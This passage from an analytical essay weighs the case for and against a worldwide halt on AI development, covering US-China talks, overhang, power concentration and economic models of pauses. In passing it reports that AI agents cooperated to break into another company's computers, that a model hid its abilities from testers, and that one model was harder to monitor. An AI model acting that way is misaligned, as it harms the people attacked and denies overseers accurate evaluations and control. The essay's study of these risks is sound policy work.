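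Progress can also come in jumps. The transformer, the design behind modern language models, is estimated to have cut the computing required by a factor of about seven, equal to nearly two years of ordinary progress. An entirely new approach might need far fewer chips, and inspectors might get no warning.

Scher and colleagues thought in November 2025 that their agreement would be technically sufficient if governments adopted it at once. They warned that it would need more invasive controls on the use of existing models if those models could already do much of the work of AI research. Models are closer to that point now, given METR's estimate of how much AI speeds up Anthropic's research. Scher and colleagues also admit that the agreement has no political support yet, and propose starting with measures to build confidence and transparency.

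### Where the United States and China stand

President Trump rejected the technology leaders' calls for a slowdown in September 2026 because he feared losing ground to China, Homeland Security Newswire reports. On 24 September, as he met President Xi Jinping in Washington, he said he wanted to leave AI "exactly where it is" and that China took the same position, according to Political Wire's *Trump Says No Moves Toward U.S.-China AI Guardrails* (2026).

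The U.S. and China agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue" on AI's risks and benefits and to set up a channel for communicating about serious incidents, according to Berkowitz (2026) in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*. The dialogue's name is misleading, because Trump uses "super intelligence" for AI in general. Berkowitz notes that it was unclear which incidents would count or what each side would tell the other. CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel as military* (2026) reports that both governments confirmed the incident channel.

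Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent expected the next round of talks, in Shenzhen in November, to include an exchange of methods for testing advanced models before release, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). Before the talks there on 19 November, Trump told Asian and Pacific leaders that he opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of AI, according to Daily Sabah's *Trump says US against 'globalist regulation' of AI in any form*.

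The main result Bessent announced was an agreement that humans should always take part in military decisions involving AI. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) also cites the Chinese state news agency, which said Xi had urged both countries to keep AI under human control. That is compatible with a halt, but Xi did not ask for one. Opponents of a moratorium point to China's ambitions, such as the superintelligence plan Alibaba's head announced, with more than $53 billion in investment.

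None of these agreements limits how capable AI may become. They resemble the confidence-building measures that Scher and colleagues would start with, but competition over chips is straining relations between the two countries. The Straits Times' *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row* reports that Washington tightened restrictions on China's access to AI technology days before the Shenzhen meeting, and that China threatened countermeasures. Under MIRI's draft, the two countries would jointly restrict chip sales to outsiders. The United States now restricts sales to China, which may make it harder to persuade Chinese officials that chip tracking is a safety measure.

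### Unjustified or infeasible?

Trump has given two different reasons for not slowing down, both reported in Financial Express's *'China has no guardrails'*. In September he dismissed the idea of an AI takeover, saying "The whole thing is a hoax". If he is right, a halt to prevent a takeover would be unjustified even if every country joined. In November he told CBS, "If we don't have it, China's going to have it," which is an argument that a halt is infeasible because China would not take part. In the same interview he said he didn't mind guardrails, provided they did not leave the United States far behind.

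People who object to a halt only because it is infeasible should support one if inspectors could guarantee that every rival complied. They should also want governments to start negotiating and working on inspections. People who would still oppose a halt under that guarantee think it is unjustified, and they need to defend that view without arguing that China would continue. Amodei claims that a pause is both infeasible and unjustified. Scher and colleagues think a halt is justified but politically impossible for now.

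Even if a worldwide halt is infeasible, it does not follow that countries should race as fast as they can. A country might still slow down as far as its lead allows, as Lifland recommends if talks with China fail.

Whether a halt is feasible depends partly on whether governments think it is justified. With Carlsmith's risks and the illustrative values above, a country needs to be 72% sure that its rival will wait before waiting becomes the better choice. Suppose it came to believe that superintelligence had a 99% chance of killing everyone, whichever country rushed to build it. Rushing would then be worth 0.01, and waiting while the rival rushed would be worth 0.004. If waiting together still carried only a 10% risk, a 1% chance that the rival would wait would be enough. A government that saw no danger would value rushing at 1 and waiting at no more than 0.7, so it would not stop under any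 inspection system.

Shared evidence of danger could therefore help a halt as much as better inspections would. The exchange of testing methods that Bessent described might provide some of that evidence, but only if both governments trusted the results.

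## Ways a halt could make things worse

Even a halt that every rival joined could raise the risk its supporters want to lower. The prior case rules this out with premise 5, that a halt is achievable and wouldn't lead to an outcome as bad. Opponents can reject that premise and accept the rest of the argument.

### Safety research with weaker models

Opponents of a pause argued in 2023 that it would limit safety researchers to studying weak models. Engineers rarely get a complex system right the first time, so they build it, watch it fail and fix it. A halt at the level of GPT-4, then OpenAI's best model, would have left researchers studying a system that already behaved fairly well. The opponents pointed to the years before 2020, when researchers had nothing like a general AI system to experiment on and produced theories that were of little use for language models.

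Later events partly support the argument that alignment researchers need stronger models to study. By 2026, agents had cooperated to break into another company's computers, and a model told to hide its abilities from testers could do so. Researchers limited to GPT-4 could only have speculated about such failures. But alignment hasn't become steadily easier as models have become stronger. GPT-6.1 Astra behaved worse than the model before it, and OpenAI found it harder to monitor than Sol. Work on weaker models has also been useful, since the fixes that AI agents found in August carried over to larger models.

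The objection that a halt would hold back safety research was strongest against a halt at the level of GPT-4. A halt today would leave researchers with models that show many of the worrying behaviours and can do some of the research themselves. The objection would still apply if a halt barred researchers from experimenting on those models, or made them wait for official permission for each experiment.

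*Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), by Texas A&M University economist Li Gan, offers a way to test how much the strength of the AI systems matters. Gan models the 18 months between AI that fully automates software engineering and AI that beats top experts at virtually everything. Without a pause, the chance of catastrophe is 75%, a figure he takes from the AI Futures Project. He then adds a 12-month pause in which the computing power normally used to improve capabilities goes to safety research.

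| Safety research at the end, compared with the start | Early knowledge still useful at the end | Best month to start the pause | Fall in risk if the pause starts at once | Fall in risk at the best time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Equally productive | All | 0 | 60.2 points | 60.2 points |
| Three times as productive | All | 0 | 59.8 points | 59.8 points |
| Equally productive | Half | 2.1 | 44.4 points | 44.4 points |
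| Three times as productive | Half | 9.2 | 44.8 points | 47.9 points |

Delaying a pause until AI models are stronger helps noticeably only if stronger models make research more productive and earlier findings also go out of date. Even then, an immediate pause brings most of the benefit. The figures are illustrative, and the modelled scenario starts with AI more capable than today's, so it can't be used to judge whether stopping now would be too early.

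### Work driven underground or abroad

A halt in one country could push AI development towards people who care less about safety. Researchers could move to a country without a halt, or rent computers there. Companies could also exploit loopholes, for example by training a model just below a legal size limit. *We're Not Ready* warns that badly designed rules could amount to an honour system, in which cautious developers withdraw and the others race ahead.

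How quickly the others would catch up depends partly on how fast training methods improve. Carlsmith cites an estimate that the computing power needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months. At that rate, a secret project with a tenth of the leader's computing power could match a paused leader in a little over two years, and one with a hundredth could do so in about four and a half. He expects progress to slow during a halt, because fewer people would work on new methods, with fewer chips for experiments.

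A follower also learns from the leader. In *Agreements Have a Clock*, Gan (2026) adopts the AI Futures Project's judgment that a rival six months behind would need about a year to catch up if the leader stopped. In his model, this means the rival must initially get about 81% of its progress from the leader's ideas. A leader that stops publishing and improving therefore slows its rival too, but only for a while.

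In the same model, some domestic rules make the leading country's own AI safer but raise the risk for the world. These rules slow the leader mainly near the end of the period, when the rival can build very capable systems of its own and catch up. This counts against a national halt more than a worldwide one. It also counts against some forms of pacing, including a cap on monthly risk and a long wait before companies may use new models for research.

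### Overhang

A halt could create an overhang, a buildup of computing power and better methods that allows a sudden jump in AI capabilities when the halt ends. If governments banned large training runs but companies kept buying chips and researchers kept improving methods, a developer could use several years of improvements at once when the ban ended. People would then have little time to notice problems in one generation of models before the next arrived.

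The size of the jump depends on what the halt covers. As an illustration, suppose the computing power available to a developer doubles every six months and better methods make each chip three times as effective every year. A three-year halt could then end in three ways:

| What the halt restricts | Growth in computing power | Gain from better methods | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large training runs only | 64 times | 27 times | 1,728 times |
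| Training runs and new chips | None | 27 times | 27 times |
| Training runs, new chips and research | None | 3.4 times | 3.4 times |

The last row assumes that research restrictions cut the yearly gain from a factor of 3 to 1.5. Developers who never stopped would also have had the 1,728-fold gain, but over three years. The jump in the top row is probably too large, because companies that couldn't train larger models would buy fewer chips, although they would still need some to serve customers.

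Restricting chips also slows the invention of new methods, because researchers need computing power to test them. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) accounts for this effect and estimates that if growth in computing power slowed to the rate implied by OpenAI's spending plans, AI that can complete month-long tasks with a 50% success rate would arrive in 2033 instead of 2029. The forecast assumes that AI systems don't start improving themselves through software alone.

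*We're Not Ready* warns that if a temporary ban covers large training runs but not work on hardware and methods, progress afterwards might be much faster than if nobody had paused, and the international race might be more intense. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues covers research as well as training, so it would leave a much smaller overhang of unused advances than the six-month pause proposed in 2023 would have left if extended to the same length.

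The AI Futures Project's proposed slowdown, "Plan A", shows how large an overhang could become. *A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* describes it as an arms control deal that lets alignment research continue. The United States and China would reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI equalled top human experts, and restart in 2040. Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* estimates that if the deal collapsed in 2033, the resulting intelligence explosion would be 25 times faster than without the deal. If it collapsed in 2040, the explosion would be about 600 times faster, so a year of progress could take less than a day. Companies would also have to publish new methods, including those too dangerous to use, so a country that broke the agreement could adopt all of them immediately. More countries and companies could start such an explosion.

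This is a serious criticism of Plan A, but a slowdown with less chip growth would not have the same problem. Governments could also lift a halt gradually and keep limits on each new training run. Opponents answer that lifting it gradually would still let developers use better hardware sooner than they otherwise could, and that politicians might lift the halt quickly once a rival was catching up.

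A jump in AI capabilities after a pause may be no more dangerous than steady progress. Gan's model includes both state risk, from time spent with capable systems, and transition risk, from each step to a stronger one. After a pause, a developer with more chips spends fewer months at each of the most dangerous capability levels, which lowers state risk. In the model, a one-year pause at the start therefore lowers the chance of catastrophe from 75% to about 70%, even if nobody learns anything about safety. A pause that starts after month 12.8 raises the chance.

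That result depends on the assumption that a large jump is no riskier than many small steps covering the same distance. People who worry about overhang reject that assumption because they think gradual progress gives society time to correct mistakes. Gan accepts that catching up quickly could add risk if danger rose more than proportionally with speed.

In this model, slowing AI development can do more harm than stopping it. If safety research achieves nothing, limits on research that slow development throughout raise the chance of catastrophe by 5.4 percentage points, because developers spend longer with each dangerous system. Requiring developers to do research with older models raises it by 16.8 points. Anthropic's 14-day wait before it uses new models in research is a much milder version of that requirement. Critics who would rather slow development than halt it therefore face a similar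 problem if people waste the extra time.

Even without a jump at the end, more chips could make an agreement harder to maintain. In Gan's model of a joint pause, a rival that secretly resumed development would at first need 12 months to catch up, but less than six after two years of growth in computing power. The other country would have less and less time to respond, so it would have to spend more on monitoring. After about 19 months, adequate monitoring would cost more than the agreement was worth. Halving the cost of monitoring would extend this to about 32 months, far short of Plan A's five-year pause.

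### Concentration of power

The broader a halt is, the more enforcement it needs. Carlsmith worries most that this enforcement could concentrate power dangerously. He is less concerned about ordinary domestic regulation, because an aviation authority can decide whether an aircraft is safe without building aircraft or merging the manufacturers.

Regulators are harder to keep separate from builders when the countries involved are rivals. An international body would have to examine how a new American model worked before approving it. If some of the body's staff might be working for China, American officials would assume that the model's methods had leaked and that a secret Chinese project could use them. Governments could avoid this by sharing all their methods or by building AI together in a single project. Or one country could enforce the rules through overwhelming military power, perhaps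 with the help of AI. A single project or a dominant country would give very few people control of the most powerful systems.

The concern about shared secrets applies most to an international halt that lets development resume once a system passes inspection. An agreement that never approved any system would avoid this problem, but it would make a permanent halt more likely. Either kind of halt would need close surveillance to catch secret research on training methods, and Carlsmith finds the surveillance needed to catch it with high confidence "extremely scary".

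Bostrom adds two ways a halt might increase government power. A strong system of control could gradually push the world towards totalitarianism. And if a government exempted national security, AI work would move from companies to the military. He expects that this could bring more destructive uses, less public oversight, a greater risk of a coup and perhaps less competent work on alignment. These dangers vary with the kind of halt:

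| Kind of halt | Its advantage | Its main danger |
|---|---|---|
| The leading company pauses alone | Needs no enforcement and is unlikely to become permanent | Lasts only until a competitor catches up |
| One government imposes a moratorium | Can last longer and bind every company in the country | Development moves to the military, or officials gain too much power |
| Countries agree a ban with inspections | Can cover military projects too | Becomes permanent, or creates a global system of control |

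Supporters of a slowdown reply that racing also concentrates power. If one company or government wins the race to superintelligence, it may control something no rival can match. Kokotajlo thinks a slower, more transparent decade could prevent that, according to Rodriguez and Cox's summary of an interview for the *80,000 Hours Podcast*. A halt might also give legislators time to adapt constitutional checks to AI. Carlsmith suggests requiring transparency and dividing oversight among several bodies whose powers expire.

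No government has yet enforced a halt, so nobody can observe which effect is larger. A halt would concentrate less power if inspectors could verify it without reading everybody's messages, and if its enforcers had no powerful AI of their own. A halt might also make democracies lose their lead to authoritarian governments, though a joint halt could in principle freeze everyone's position. Carlsmith thinks people in AI safety have often been too unwilling to admit this trade-off.

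### Political costs

A campaign for a halt can do harm even if it never succeeds. Bostrom suggests that if governments ignored the warnings and no catastrophe followed, people would take the next warning less seriously. If governments did pause and found no danger, the public might decide the pause had been pointless and oppose a later one that was needed. AI companies might respond to the campaign by playing down the risks and sidelining their safety researchers. Attitudes could become so polarised that legislators couldn't pass even modest rules.

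The Future of Life Institute's 2023 letter is a partial test of whether a call for a pause that comes to seem unnecessary discredits later ones. Nobody adopted the six-month pause, and no AI catastrophe followed, yet support for restraint spread to Congress and the heads of two leading AI companies. The letter evidently didn't discredit later calls, but the break-ins of 2026 gave people a new reason for concern, so its history doesn't show what would have happened without them. A real pause would also have been far more disruptive than an open letter, and people might have been less forgiving if it had seemed unnecessary.

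An ineffective pause could waste political support that advocates would need later. *Five counterintuitive insights from Plan A* argues that such a pause might also use up a lead over competitors and leave more chips in the world. It still describes a simple slowdown as probably better than none, but argues that managing the slowdown carefully would add more benefit than the simple slowdown itself. Bostrom also notes that calls for a pause could help even if no pause follows, for example by persuading governments to fund safety research as a more acceptable alternative.

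### Other dangers and the Cato Institute's case

A halt would prolong exposure to threats that more advanced AI might reduce. Carlsmith puts the risk of an existential catastrophe from causes other than AI at roughly 0.1% a year, though misuse of existing AI could raise it. At 0.1% a year, a ten-year halt would add at most about one percentage point of risk, even if superintelligence would have removed all of it. Superintelligence might also create new threats, and its first years might not be safe, so the benefit of building it sooner could be less than 0.1% a year.

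The Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, made a version of this argument about cybersecurity after Sanders's August letter. In *Senator Sanders' Call for an AI Pause Conflates Different Issues*, Londoño (2026) argues that defenders need the strongest models to find weaknesses before attackers do, and that a pause would let attackers catch up because they can make up for a weaker model with more human labour. He regards the Hugging Face attack as a more serious loss of control than the other incidents, but thinks it should lead to better test environments instead of a halt.

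His argument about defenders is plausible if attackers keep improving while responsible companies stop, as they might under a pause limited to three American companies. It is weaker against a worldwide halt, which would restrict attackers' models too. Defenders could also keep using existing models and, like attackers, add human labour. More capable models don't always favour defenders, since the agents that attacked Hugging Face found a new way in that nobody had yet protected.

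Londoño also rejects Sanders's example of AI-designed viruses, because the viruses kill bacteria, including strains that had evolved resistance to a natural virus. They might one day treat infections that antibiotics can't, so Sanders was wrong to present them only as a threat. But their usefulness doesn't rule out a similar method producing a harmful virus. Londoño then warns that a pause would stop AI from helping young entrepreneurs, farmers and local governments. Many of those uses rely on existing models, which most proposals would leave in service.

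### What opponents would have to show

Bostrom lists 14 ways a pause could backfire. A long list makes failure look likely without showing that it is, as with Hinton's "countless" routes to extinction. Some of Bostrom's outcomes are alternatives to each other, such as a halt that everyone evades and one that never ends. Others, such as extra paperwork, would do far less harm than a catastrophe.

Suppose a successful halt would lower the risk of catastrophe by g percentage points and a backfire would raise it by h. If b is the chance of a backfire, the halt lowers the expected risk when

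(1 − b)g > bh

If a successful halt would lower the risk by 10 percentage points and a backfire would raise it by 5, a halt lowers the risk on average unless its chance of backfiring is above about 67%. If success would lower the risk by only 2 points and a backfire would raise it by 20, a 10% chance of backfiring is too high. Nobody has supplied reliable values for the chance of backfiring or the size of either effect, and all three would differ between a company's six-week delay and a worldwide ban.

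Governments can address several of the objections by letting researchers study existing models, limiting chips as well as training, refusing military exemptions and lifting restrictions in stages. But these measures have to work together, and some make other problems worse. A ban on research reduces overhang but requires more surveillance, and an approval process makes a permanent halt less likely but may expose countries' secrets. Supporters of a halt therefore can't assume that governments will get every detail right.

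Opponents of a halt have to meet the same standard when they claim that it would be more dangerous than building. To make the overhang argument, they would need evidence that chips would accumulate during the halt, that governments would lift the restrictions suddenly, and that the resulting jump in capabilities would add more danger than the extra safety research done during the halt removed. The first claim is well supported for a ban on training runs alone, but the other two are mostly guesses about politics and about systems that don't exist yet.
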